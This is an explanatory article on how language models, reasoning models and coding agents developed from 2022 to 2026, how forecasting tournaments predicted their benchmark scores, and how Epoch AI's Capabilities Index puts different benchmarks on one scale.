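# The speed of AI progress from 2022 to 2025, and revised expectations about self-improvement and robots

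## From chatbots to reasoning models and agents, 2022 to 2025

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what comes next. In November 2022 the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot built on such a model. By the end of 2025 programmers were giving models of the same basic kind whole tasks, such as finding and fixing a bug in a large program. People still disagree about how fast that change was, who predicted it, whether AI has begun to speed up its own development, and how much of the progress has carried over to robots and driverless cars. Many of these disagreements depend on how the systems work, so this section explains that first.

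### Predicting text, then pleasing readers

Developers build a language model in stages, and the first is pre-training. They gather a very large body of text (web pages, books, computer code) and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given a stretch of text, it returns a probability for every token that might come next. The training program looks up the token that came next in the original text and calculates a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 2.3 when p is 0.1 and about 0.7 when p is 0.5. The program then adjusts the parameters very slightly to lower the penalty and moves on to more text. After enough training, the model can continue almost any text. It is hard to continue a chemistry textbook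 or a Python script without knowing some chemistry or Python, so the model also picks up a good deal of knowledge as it learns to predict text.

A pre-trained model is trained to continue text, which is different from helping a user. Given a question, it may well produce four more, because questions on the web often come in lists. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI researchers worked on this problem. They started with GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, and fine-tuned it, meaning that they trained it further on a much smaller, carefully chosen dataset. Human labelers compared the model's outputs, and the researchers used those preferences as a reward. The resulting InstructGPT models had the same architecture as GPT-3 and differed from it only in the extra training on human data. The labelers judged their answers more appropriate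 than GPT-3's, and the models followed explicit constraints in instructions more reliably.

OpenAI trained ChatGPT with nearly the same method, adding dialogue. According to OpenAI (2022), trainers first wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. Trainers then ranked several alternative replies to the same message. OpenAI used the rankings to train a separate reward model that could score new replies without human help, then trained the chatbot on those scores with reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring behaviour more probable. This made the model usable for people who had never used one before. However, the reward measured what trainers liked, and OpenAI acknowledged that the training had "no source of truth". Trainers liked long answers that looked thorough, so the model became long-winded.

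ChatGPT's launch post includes a programming question that it answered wrongly, though the answer was fluent, full of caveats and in the right vocabulary. A user pastes about a dozen lines of Go, a programming language, and complains that an error never surfaces. The code starts a second task alongside the main one, and the second task should send its error back through a channel, a kind of pipe between tasks. ChatGPT suggested that nothing ever closes the channel and offered a line to close it, but the second line of the user's code already arranges for that. The proposed line also misspells the channel's name, which Go would reject. With the spelling corrected, the program would close the channel twice and crash. The error probably never surfaces because the two tasks are waiting for each other. The second task cannot finish sending until the main task receives, and the main task may be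 waiting for a cancel signal that the second task gives only after its message has gone through.

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, could take images as well as text, handled longer documents and did better at programming and in exams. OpenAI did not publish its size or the amount of computation used to train it. It was the leading model for about a year. According to AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), a yearly survey from Stanford University, Anthropic's Claude 3 outperformed GPT-4 on nearly all the industry's usual tests in March 2024, and by July Meta had released Llama 3.1 405B, an openly available model that rivalled many closed ones. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, from February 2024, could take in a million tokens at once, compared with 128,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. To a user, all of these models still behaved much like ChatGPT and began answering a question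 almost immediately.

### Training on answers that a program can check

Some problems have answers that can be checked without a trainer's opinion, such as a maths problem with a known result or a piece of code that has to pass tests. Reinforcement learning on such problems produced the reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released an early version of the first prominent one, o1, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) says little about the training except that reinforcement learning improved the model's chain of thought, the working that it writes out before its answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave more detail in January 2025, when it described how it had trained DeepSeek-R1.

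DeepSeek began with a pre-trained model and, in a first experiment that it called R1-Zero, gave it no worked examples to imitate. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes the rewards, which came from fixed rules alone. A program checked whether the final answer matched the known one or whether the code ran properly, and whether the output had the required format. For each question the model produced 16 attempts, according to lecture slides from Stanford CS224R (2026), a university course. The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, then grades each attempt against the others in its group:

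A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the reward for attempt i, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over all 16 attempts. Suppose that a right answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and four of the 16 are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt gets a grade of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the right attempts and lowers it for those in the wrong ones. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, the rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from that question. The method therefore works best on problems that the model solves some of the time.

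R1-Zero reasoned well, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, DeepSeek first trained the model on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning, then ran the reinforcement learning (Guo et al., *DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). It fine-tuned the model on the best outputs and on ordinary writing tasks. A second round of reinforcement learning then brought back human preferences to make the model more helpful and harmless.

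The Stanford slides show that R1-Zero's answers became more accurate and longer during training, although the rules rewarded correctness and format, not length. Longer answers probably help because a language model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token. If it has to state the result of a long problem straight away, all the work must fit into one step. If it writes out intermediate results first, it can do more calculation, and later tokens can build on earlier ones or correct them. Attempts that include some checking and a second try come out right more often, which is probably why training makes both more common.

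OpenAI reported that o1's accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more computation used to answer each question. In OpenAI's results for the 2024 AIME, a hard exam for American high-school students, GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model from May 2024, solved about 12% of the problems (9% in the table at the end of the same post). o1 solved 74% with a single try at each problem, 83% with a vote among 64 tries, and 93% when a learned scoring function picked from 1,000 tries. Voting and scoring use more computation per problem but leave o1 itself unchanged. In an older example on the Stanford slides, voting raised the score of a maths model called Minerva from 33.6% to 50.3% on a test, but the gains from voting alone flatten out before 100 samples.

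The AIME is the benchmark in this comparison. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. OpenAI used the AIME because two older maths benchmarks were saturated, meaning that leading models scored too high on them to be told apart.

o1 was not better at everything. It cost nearly six times as much as GPT-4o and was 30 times slower, by the AI Index's count. The people who compared answers for OpenAI did not prefer the early version on some writing tasks, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results* describes its scores on that organisation's puzzles as only modest. That last weakness did not survive long. On 20 December 2024 OpenAI presented o3, its successor, which scored 87.5% on a private set of the same puzzles.

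A reasoning model given the Go snippet from 2022 would have a much better chance with it. It could use a few hundred tokens to trace who sends, who receives and what each task is waiting for, find the line that already closes the channel, rule out an unclosed channel as the cause, and identify the deadlock. It might then propose a channel with room for one message, so that the second task doesn't have to wait. But with only a dozen lines of code, it couldn't confirm that the main task waits for the cancel signal. That depends on code the user never pasted, and a model in a chat window can't run anything to find out.

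### Acting, reading the result, acting again

An agent is a model that acts in steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line, and receives the results. An ordinary program gives the model a goal and a list of available commands. The model still works by predicting tokens, which it uses to write one of the commands in a fixed format. The program runs the command, which may change files, then adds the result to the model's input text and calls the model again. This repeats until the model marks the job as finished or reaches a limit.

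On 22 October 2024, Anthropic released an early general agent feature called computer use. It let Claude 3.5 Sonnet move the cursor, type and complete tasks on a user's computer, reading the screen again after each action. Google's Gemini 2 gained computer control in December. The command line is a more natural tool for programming than the screen and cursor, and in 2025 coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex brought the same cycle of acting and checking the result into ordinary software work.

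If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and never repairs a mistake, it completes a 100-step job correctly only about 37% of the time. Long tasks therefore require an agent to detect when something has gone wrong and try another way, which reinforcement learning had encouraged reasoning models to do. That is probably part of why coding agents took off only after o1.

Given the Go request, a coding agent of 2025 would first open the project and search for the function that the main task runs. Suppose it finds that this function does loop until it receives the cancel signal. The agent writes a small test in which the second task fails at once, runs it, and sees it hang. It then changes the channel to hold one message and reruns the test, and the error comes through. Finally, it runs the project's other tests to check that the change broke nothing else, and reports back. In 2022 ChatGPT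 had twice answered that it was difficult to say without more context, whereas the agent can find that context itself and run tests to see whether its repair works.

Models still fail at some programming tasks. Playtech.ro's *Un test de programare arată cât de mult plătesc companiile pentru AI* describes an experiment in which the technology publication VentureBeat planted five kinds of fault in a real program of about 8,400 lines. Four models each had three attempts at each fault, with up to 70 tool calls per attempt for reading files, searching and editing. The best, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, passed 10 of its 15 attempts, and no model repaired the hardest case, where two errors masked each other. Fifteen attempts per model are too few to rank the models, but enough to show that models of late 2026 still have difficulty with faults whose symptoms point away from their causes.

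Most ChatGPT users saw little of the change. In Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (December 2025), Shakeel Hashim argued that the year's advances showed most in coding agents, which most people, including journalists and policymakers, never use. He cited a report that OpenAI was finding that better models made little difference to the average person's queries. Companies still did not slow their releases. Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, Anthropic Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November and OpenAI GPT-5.2 on 11 December, according to SlashGear's *Is OpenAI Falling Behind In The Artificial Intelligence 'Arms Race'?*.

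### Where the gains came from

Until 2024, people usually attributed better models to increases in training compute, the amount of calculation used in training. Developers increased it by training models with more parameters on more text, using more chips for longer. Researchers had worked out scaling laws that relate this compute to the quality of a model's predictions. *o1 a technical primer* presents o1 as the start of another such relationship, in which more computation at the time of answering leads to better decisions.

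Better algorithms are a separate source of progress, since they get the same result from less calculation. The AI Index mentions Inflection-2.5, a March 2024 model that performed at GPT-4's level with 40% of the computing resources. It also notes that the smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had 540 billion parameters in 2022 and 3.8 billion in 2024, a 142-fold drop. This drop probably overstates the saving in training compute, because developers can train a small model on far more text per parameter.

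In practice, these sources of progress are hard to separate. The reinforcement learning behind o1 was an algorithmic advance, but it also used training compute and made extra computation per answer worthwhile. A developer pays for training once, whereas someone pays for a longer answer every time a user asks a question. Because the computation per answer can vary, a model also no longer has a single score. o1 had at least three scores on the same exam, depending on how much computation OpenAI allowed it, so anyone charting or predicting progress has to choose which score to use.

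Most predictions about AI take one of two forms. A probability forecast is an estimate of the chance that a claim will turn out to be true, such as a 20% chance that a model passes a given score by a given date. A median forecast is the value that a forecaster thinks is as likely to be too high as too low. A group's median forecast is the middle value when its members' answers are put in order.

In mid-November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of nine benchmarks, with 65 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). At their highest settings, Fable 5.2 cost $26.54 per task on the index and Astra cost $4.00.

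## Forecasts of test scores and what happened

In a forecasting tournament, people record probabilities and medians before the event, and the organisers later compare these with the outcome. Benchmarks suit this format because a test score leaves fairly little to argue about. Four such exercises are the main evidence for the common claim that forecasters always underestimate AI.

### The Hypermind competition of 2021

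In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at the University of California, Berkeley, opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Between 60 and 70 people predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. They gave a probability distribution for each date, so Steinhardt could check both how far off they were and how sure they had been.

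Two of the benchmarks use text. MATH consists of problems from American high-school maths contests, and the model must produce the answer itself. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, computer-science undergraduates scored between 40% and 90% on it. The best model scored about 7% when MATH came out in 2021, and the benchmark's creators wrote that accuracy was rising only very slowly with model size. MMLU, the broad test of knowledge, is multiple-choice. The other two benchmarks use images. In Something Something v2, a model identifies what is happening in a short video. Adversarial CIFAR-10 tests robustness by having a model label small photographs that someone has altered slightly to fool it.

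| Benchmark | Crowd's forecast for June 2022 | Best score in June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Both text results were far in the tails of the crowd's distributions. The forecasters had thought it extremely unlikely that any model would pass 20% on MATH by then. They had forecast a score of about 52% for June 2025, and even that had surprised Steinhardt. On the robustness benchmark, progress fell about four points short of the forecast. Steinhardt found this worrying because it suggested that capabilities were advancing faster than safety.

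The 50.3% came from Google's Minerva, using voting. Even without voting, Minerva scored 33.6%, far above anything the crowd considered likely. Google published the result on 30 June 2022, the day the first forecasts fell due. By Steinhardt's account the previous record was about 7%, so if Google had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too optimistic. The crowd's forecast for the following year would still have been too low, since it originally predicted 21% for June 2023.

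Hypermind's cap on the width of forecasters' distributions probably explains some of the miss on MMLU but little of the miss on MATH. The cap applied to some questions and sometimes kept forecasters from leaving room for a big jump. In a comment on Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), a participant recalled that it had severely limited some predictions. He also suspected that the current scores, which Hypermind displayed, had drawn less informed people towards low numbers. Eli Lifland, who had published his own entries, saw a 40% chance that a less restrictive format would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% interval. For MATH, he was about 90% sure that the result would still have exceeded his 95th percentile.

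Steinhardt had a second check, a forecast of the 2026 MATH score that he had bought for about $2,500 from Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record and an interest in AI. They used software without a cap. The June 2022 score was already at roughly their 75th percentile for 2026. This also makes it harder to blame the forecasting error on Hypermind's prizes, which averaged about $20 per question for each participant.

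After that first year, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023. The best MATH score by then was 69.6%, from a fine-tuned GPT-4. This was at his 41st percentile, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a lower score. On MMLU, GPT-4 reached 86.4%, which was at his 66th percentile. Both results are unremarkable for a good forecast. Steinhardt ranked the crowd on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, slightly ahead of himself. He ranked Hypermind's forecasters last, even though their forecasts closed a month after his. The MMLU result again fell far outside their distribution. Their median forecast for it in July 2022 had been 72.5%, which Steinhardt called too low at the time because combining two already published methods should give about 74%.

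Steinhardt had also written down his reasons, so these could be checked as well as his numbers. For MATH, he had imagined gains from better voting, more mathematical training data and better prompts. The score rose by about 19 points, and he credited roughly 11 to a larger and better-trained model and 8 to fine-tuning on step-by-step solutions. He had forgotten that newer models also train on more data. He had also not allowed for a new model falling behind an older one in some respects. The new record-holder had been trained on a much smaller amount of specialised maths text than Minerva.

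*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, interprets these two years as showing that machine-learning researchers improved by the second year and superforecasters (generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions) did not. The evidence for that interpretation is thin. Apart from Steinhardt's own remarks, there were no recorded predictions from researchers in 2021, only his impression that most colleagues expected even less than he did. The ones who did well in 2023 were Steinhardt, on two questions, and a group of experts from a different tournament. As Steinhardt pointed out, people who register forecasts may simply be better at forecasting than people who share their expectations in casual conversation.

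### How a forecast distribution gets its score

Being close is only part of what a scoring rule rewards. A common rule, the logarithmic score, compares the probability that a forecaster placed near the true value with what a completely ignorant forecaster would have placed there:

S = ln( p(x) / u )

Here x is the outcome, p(x) is the forecaster's probability density at that outcome (the probability per percentage point), and u is the density of a flat forecast that treats every test score from 0% to 100% as equally likely, which is 0.01 per point. A forecast that scores zero is therefore no better than the flat forecast. The training penalty for language models uses the same logarithm with the opposite sign.

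For June 2023, the crowd's median forecast on Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* was 76.3%, and the middle half of its distribution ran from 70.7% to 79.5%. The result was 69.6%, below that range. A bell curve with a standard deviation of 6.5 points reasonably approximates the crowd's forecast. Its density at 69.6% is about 0.036 per point, 3.6 times that of the flat forecast, so the crowd's score is ln 3.6, or about 1.28. This is clearly positive, even though the crowd overestimated progress by almost seven points.

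Now imagine a more confident forecaster with the same median and a standard deviation of only 2 points.

| Forecast (median 76.3%) | Score if the result is 76.3% | Score if the result is 69.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 6.5 points | +1.81 | +1.28 |
| Standard deviation 2 points | +2.99 | −2.62 |

Confidence would have earned this forecaster an extra 1.2 if the median had been exactly right. It costs 3.9 given what happened. Exaggeration doesn't pay on average either. Someone who believes that an event has a 70% chance expects a log score of −0.61 if she says 70%, and −0.93 if she says 95%. Forecasters call such a rule proper, because honest reporting gives the best expected score. (Metaculus' published scores are on a different scale, so they do not match the ones in the table.)

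This is also why a cap on width matters so much, since it pushes an unsure forecaster towards the lower row of the table.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much broader tournament from June to October 2022. It put 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics to 169 people, roughly half of them superforecasters and half experts on particular risks. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, describes a four-stage process in which participants refined their forecasts in teams and earned rewards for accuracy and for written arguments that made others more accurate.

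By 2025 the institute could check 38 of the questions, among them four on AI test results. QuALITY, which is new here, is a test of reading comprehension on long passages. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened, presumably meaning a result at least that good:

| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
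|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score reached | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score reached | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Part of the gap between the superforecasters and the experts came from who knew about Minerva's result, which was published at about the time the first forecasts were due. Steinhardt found in the tournament's data that the superforecasters' first-round 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, only a few points above Minerva's score. They later raised their forecasts, and at least one team cited the first Hypermind results as a warning against underestimating progress, but even their final forecasts gave the actual MATH score less than one chance in ten. The experts' final median for 2024 was 80%, and they too gave little probability to scores much higher than that.

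Forecasters gave their lowest numbers on the Olympiad question. The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for students under 20. Contestants write full proofs for six problems worth seven points each, so a perfect score is 42. In 2024 a Google system took two to three days to solve four problems, which was enough for a silver medal. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). That was exactly the threshold for a gold medal. Their models solved five problems but failed on the sixth, which is usually the hardest. Five human contestants had perfect scores.

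A year later, in July 2026, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, the Chinese company behind the RedNote app, each claimed 42 out of 42, including full marks on the sixth problem. Xiaohongshu says in The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) that companies received the problems only after the students had finished, had to answer within a time limit without human help, and sent their solutions to the organisers for grading. Seven of the 666 students also scored 42. Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, then gave the problems to four other models, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported 42 points for each. His test deserves less weight because, according to Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026), AI agents built on Claude graded those answers, while the Olympiad's organisers graded the two Chinese entries.

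The experts' forecasts about AI were closer than the superforecasters', but across all 38 resolved questions the two groups were almost equally accurate, and the small difference was not statistically significant. On climate technology both groups were too optimistic, the experts more so. The experts had expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters had expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the experts' median forecast was 60 times the actual amount and the superforecasters' was 32 times. Specialists in both fields expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, so the AI experts' smaller errors may partly reflect a general optimism about their own subject.

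Simply assuming that nothing would change, or that the current trend would continue, also did at least as well as the typical participant. Many of the 38 questions concerned rare events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly, which favours both methods. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical participant and may have been slightly more accurate than assuming no change, but it was no more accurate than extending the trend.

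### The Metaculus AI progress tournament

The two earlier exercises had only a handful of AI questions each. Metaculus ran a larger set of 111 questions, which the foundation Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019. Their deadlines ranged from six months to more than six years away. By June 2023, 69 of them had clear answers. Open Philanthropy (2023) published an analysis of whether the crowd's forecasts were biased.

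The analysis found the percentile of the forecast at which each true value fell. If a crowd has no bias, the true values should be spread evenly, with a tenth below the 10th percentile, half below the 50th, and so on. If it underestimates progress, they cluster at high percentiles. The 69 questions together showed no sign of bias, but signs appeared when the analysis separated them into four kinds.

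- On benchmark scores, the crowd expected too little.
- On compute, such as the calculation that a dollar buys or the total power of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, it expected too much.
- It also expected too many research papers in particular subfields of machine learning.
- On economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, it expected slightly too much, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

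Errors in opposite directions cancelled out in the total. When the crowd was too optimistic, it tended to be far too optimistic, with the true value more likely to fall below the 10th percentile of its forecast than between the 10th and the 50th.

The analysis gives reasons to be cautious about concluding that AI does surprisingly well on neat tests and surprisingly little outside them. The 500 fastest supercomputers mostly run scientific simulations, and some of the top ones have none of the graphics processors that AI developers use. The number of papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in the field. Most of the questions were also due to be resolved before ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released or very soon after, so the economic ones provide little evidence about the boom that followed.

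The crowd's accuracy was modest. Its average log score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all Metaculus questions with numerical answers. If those are natural logarithms, the crowd typically put about twice as much probability near the true value as a flat forecast would. About 70% of its forecasts beat the flat one. A rate like that can still reflect good forecasting. A Metaculus employee pointed out that even a perfect forecast of the sum of two dice loses to a flat forecast one time in three, when an unlikely sum comes up. Metaculus has also analysed all the AI questions on its site and concluded that its forecasts clearly outperform naive baselines.

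### The survey for the end of 2025

Near the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a publication that explains AI developments, asked its readers to make forecasts for 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, later reviewed the results with the survey's organisers. The 421 respondents were mostly people early in their careers with some experience of AI, and half expected human-level AI by 2030. They were far from a random sample, even of people who work on AI.

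The survey covered five benchmarks. RE-Bench contains open-ended machine-learning engineering problems, scored so that 0 is the level of the code the model starts from and 1 is the level of human experts. SWE-bench Verified uses real software problems from the code-sharing site GitHub, and Cybench uses professional hacking-competition tasks. OSWorld tests simple jobs on a computer desktop, and FrontierMath contains very hard maths problems.

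| Question | At the start | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

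Most of the median benchmark forecasts were close, especially by the standards of 2022. The clear exception was Cybench, where the median was 20 points too low. Epoch AI concluded from respondents' written reasons that some had not extended the existing trend, while others had expected companies to keep high hacking scores quiet to avoid scrutiny. Epoch AI called the OSWorld median fairly close when the best score was listed as 66.3%, but later corrected that score to 72.6%, leaving a gap of more than 12 points. OSWorld's maintainers also changed most of its tasks during the year, so it's hard to say exactly what respondents were forecasting in January.

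Respondents overestimated SWE-bench Verified scores and public concern. They expected high SWE-bench Verified scores because reasoning models would be good at such tasks, companies trained hard for this benchmark, and scores tend to rise quickly once they reach the middle of the range. Epoch AI thought these arguments were sound and was puzzled that the result was not higher. The median forecast of 88% looks ambitious, though, because it required one model to solve about as many problems as all the models in Epoch AI's tests had solved between them (87%). A few respondents also expected job losses and safety worries to push public concern above 5%, but it barely moved.

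The survey's median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, partly because it combined two groups that were wrong in opposite directions. While the survey was open, OpenAI presented o3 and reported a score of about 24%, up from a previous best of 2%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that this score already exceeded the median forecast of the earlier respondents, a year ahead of time. According to Epoch AI, the median before o3 was around 30 points too low, and the median after it was around 10 points too high. Epoch AI's own reviewer was also too optimistic, expecting in May 2025 that the score would clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year.

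Revenue was the largest surprise. The survey's starting figure was out of date because its number for OpenAI came from August 2024. By December, the three companies' true total was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would have brought it to at most $19.2 billion even from the December figure, but it grew almost fivefold.

The survey also had four questions about whether OpenAI would raise the danger levels it assigned to its own models. OpenAI dropped one category, persuasion, before the end of the year, and it raised the levels for the other three. Respondents had given a 60% chance to the increase for cybersecurity and 65% for autonomous action, but only 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Many had doubted that a model could meaningfully help people with only basic training in a relevant field.

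Some respondents also gave 80% intervals, which should contain the true value about 80% of the time. The intervals for RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld contained it 86% or 87% of the time, which suggests slight underconfidence. The intervals for Cybench contained it 70% of the time, and those for revenue 58%. Fewer than half of the respondents gave a usable interval, and those who did may have thought harder than the rest.

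### Do forecasters always underestimate AI?

Forecasts have sometimes overestimated AI progress, and not only on robustness and supercomputers. Planned Obsolescence describes a 2016 survey in which AI researchers overestimated progress in robotics and game-playing but underestimated it in language. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of unsolved questions in mathematics, that year. *2025 in AI predictions* marks Musk's prediction as mostly false and the other as false.

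The evidence is much stronger for the narrower claim that, from 2021 to 2023, most forecasters underestimated how well language models would do on benchmarks. How much this shows depends partly on who chooses the forecasting questions. Organisers want benchmarks on which models still do badly but might improve, and once a benchmark is well known, companies work to raise their scores on it. Forecasters are also usually asked to predict the best result from any model using any permitted method, which can rise but never fall. Benchmarks like these will tend to show faster progress than AI makes on the average useful task.

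This is a good reason not to treat a surprise on MATH as a surprise about AI in general, but it doesn't excuse the forecasts. The Hypermind forecasters knew which benchmark Steinhardt had chosen and that the question was about a record, and they could have allowed for both.

The questions also overlap. MATH and MMLU appear in both the Hypermind competition and the 2022 tournament, and a single model can settle several questions at once. GPT-4 set the MMLU record in 2023 and, after fine-tuning, the MATH record too. If the four AI outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' 2022 probabilities would put the chance of all four at 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023, or about 1 in 32,000. If one common cause, such as better language models, drove all of them, the chance could be as high as that of the least likely outcome, 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. The true figure is somewhere in between. For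 the experts, the same calculation gives 1 in 500 and 1 in 12. The superforecasters look mistaken in either case, but the experts may have had a single piece of moderately bad luck.

By 2025 the median forecasts of benchmark scores were much more accurate. Some forecasters had probably learned, since anyone who remembered Minerva had a reason to allow for large jumps. But the 2025 forecasters were a different group, whom the AI Digest had recruited from an audience that already expected rapid progress. The shorter time to the deadline is a weaker explanation than it seems, because the Hypermind forecasters also had less than a year to go in their first round, and accuracy in the Metaculus tournament did not depend on how far away the deadline was.

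Forecasters' accuracy had little relation to their broader views about the future. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later predicted benchmark scores about equally well. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between accuracy on its resolved questions and beliefs about the risk of human extinction.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the 2025 survey, has since made forecasts about tasks that are less like exams. In January 2026 she listed five tasks that she gave AI about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones that she put at about 20%. In Planned Obsolescence (2026) she scored them in mid-August, with a lot of help from AI models. Of the easier tasks, AI had solved the hardest Olympiad problem and finished a Pokémon game, and had probably produced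 a simple visual novel. It had not yet managed the short film, and she could not tell whether an agent could organise a child's birthday party. Of the harder tasks, AI had arguably managed only one, a publishable paper in mathematics or theoretical computer science. If her probabilities were well calibrated, AI would be expected to manage about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December, so they may prove quite accurate. However, she judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

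Cotra also noted that she had picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI. AI progress was well ahead of her expectations in mathematics and roughly on track in logistics. She knew of no AI agent that had organised a wedding for 100 guests from start to finish, and thought she would have heard of one.

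## The Epoch Capabilities Index, one scale for many tests

Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two, which makes it hard to measure progress over a longer period. When FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's maths benchmark, launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Claude Opus 4.5 still scored below 10% in early 2026, but Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released that June, reached 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

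The first and last of these scores come from different sets of problems. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version of Tier 4 with 43 problems, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A correct answer gets no credit if the answer key is wrong, so the corrections probably account for some of the rise. They can't account for most of it, since a perfect model would still have scored above 50% with errors at that rate.

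ARC Prize's original ARC-AGI puzzles also stopped being useful for comparing the best models. o1 scored modestly on them in September 2024. In July 2026 ARC Prize verified a score of 97.5% for Claude Opus 5.

A benchmark so hard that every model scores 0% also can't be used to compare them. Measuring a trend over several years therefore requires combining results from different tests, and Epoch AI built its Capabilities Index (ECI) to do this.

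### From test scores to one number

The index borrows from item response theory, which education researchers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, with funding from Google DeepMind. They give each model m a capability, C_m, and each benchmark b a difficulty, D_b, and a slope, α_b. The predicted score is

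score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The sigmoid function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes on either side of that point.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, with WeirdML, an equally difficult set of machine-learning coding problems with a slope of 0.08. A model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, but about 35 on WeirdML. The best models have recently gained about 14 points a year. At that pace, ARC-AGI scores can distinguish the leading models for about 11 months, and WeirdML scores for two and a half years. These periods agree well with Epoch AI's observation that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

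An example with invented scores and slopes shows how the method places two models on one scale when only one of them has taken both tests.

| | Easy benchmark (slope 0.1) | Hard benchmark (slope 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 20% |
| Model B | not tested | 80% |

Rearranged, the formula gives C − D = ln(p / (1 − p)) / α for a score of p. If we arbitrarily place model A at 130, its 80% on the easy benchmark puts it ln 4 / 0.1, or about 14 points, above that benchmark's difficulty, which must therefore be 116. Its 20% on the hard benchmark puts it about 7 points below that benchmark's difficulty, which must be 137. Model B scored 80% on the hard benchmark, so it is about 7 points above 137, at 144. The formula then predicts that B would score 94% on the easy benchmark, which it never took.

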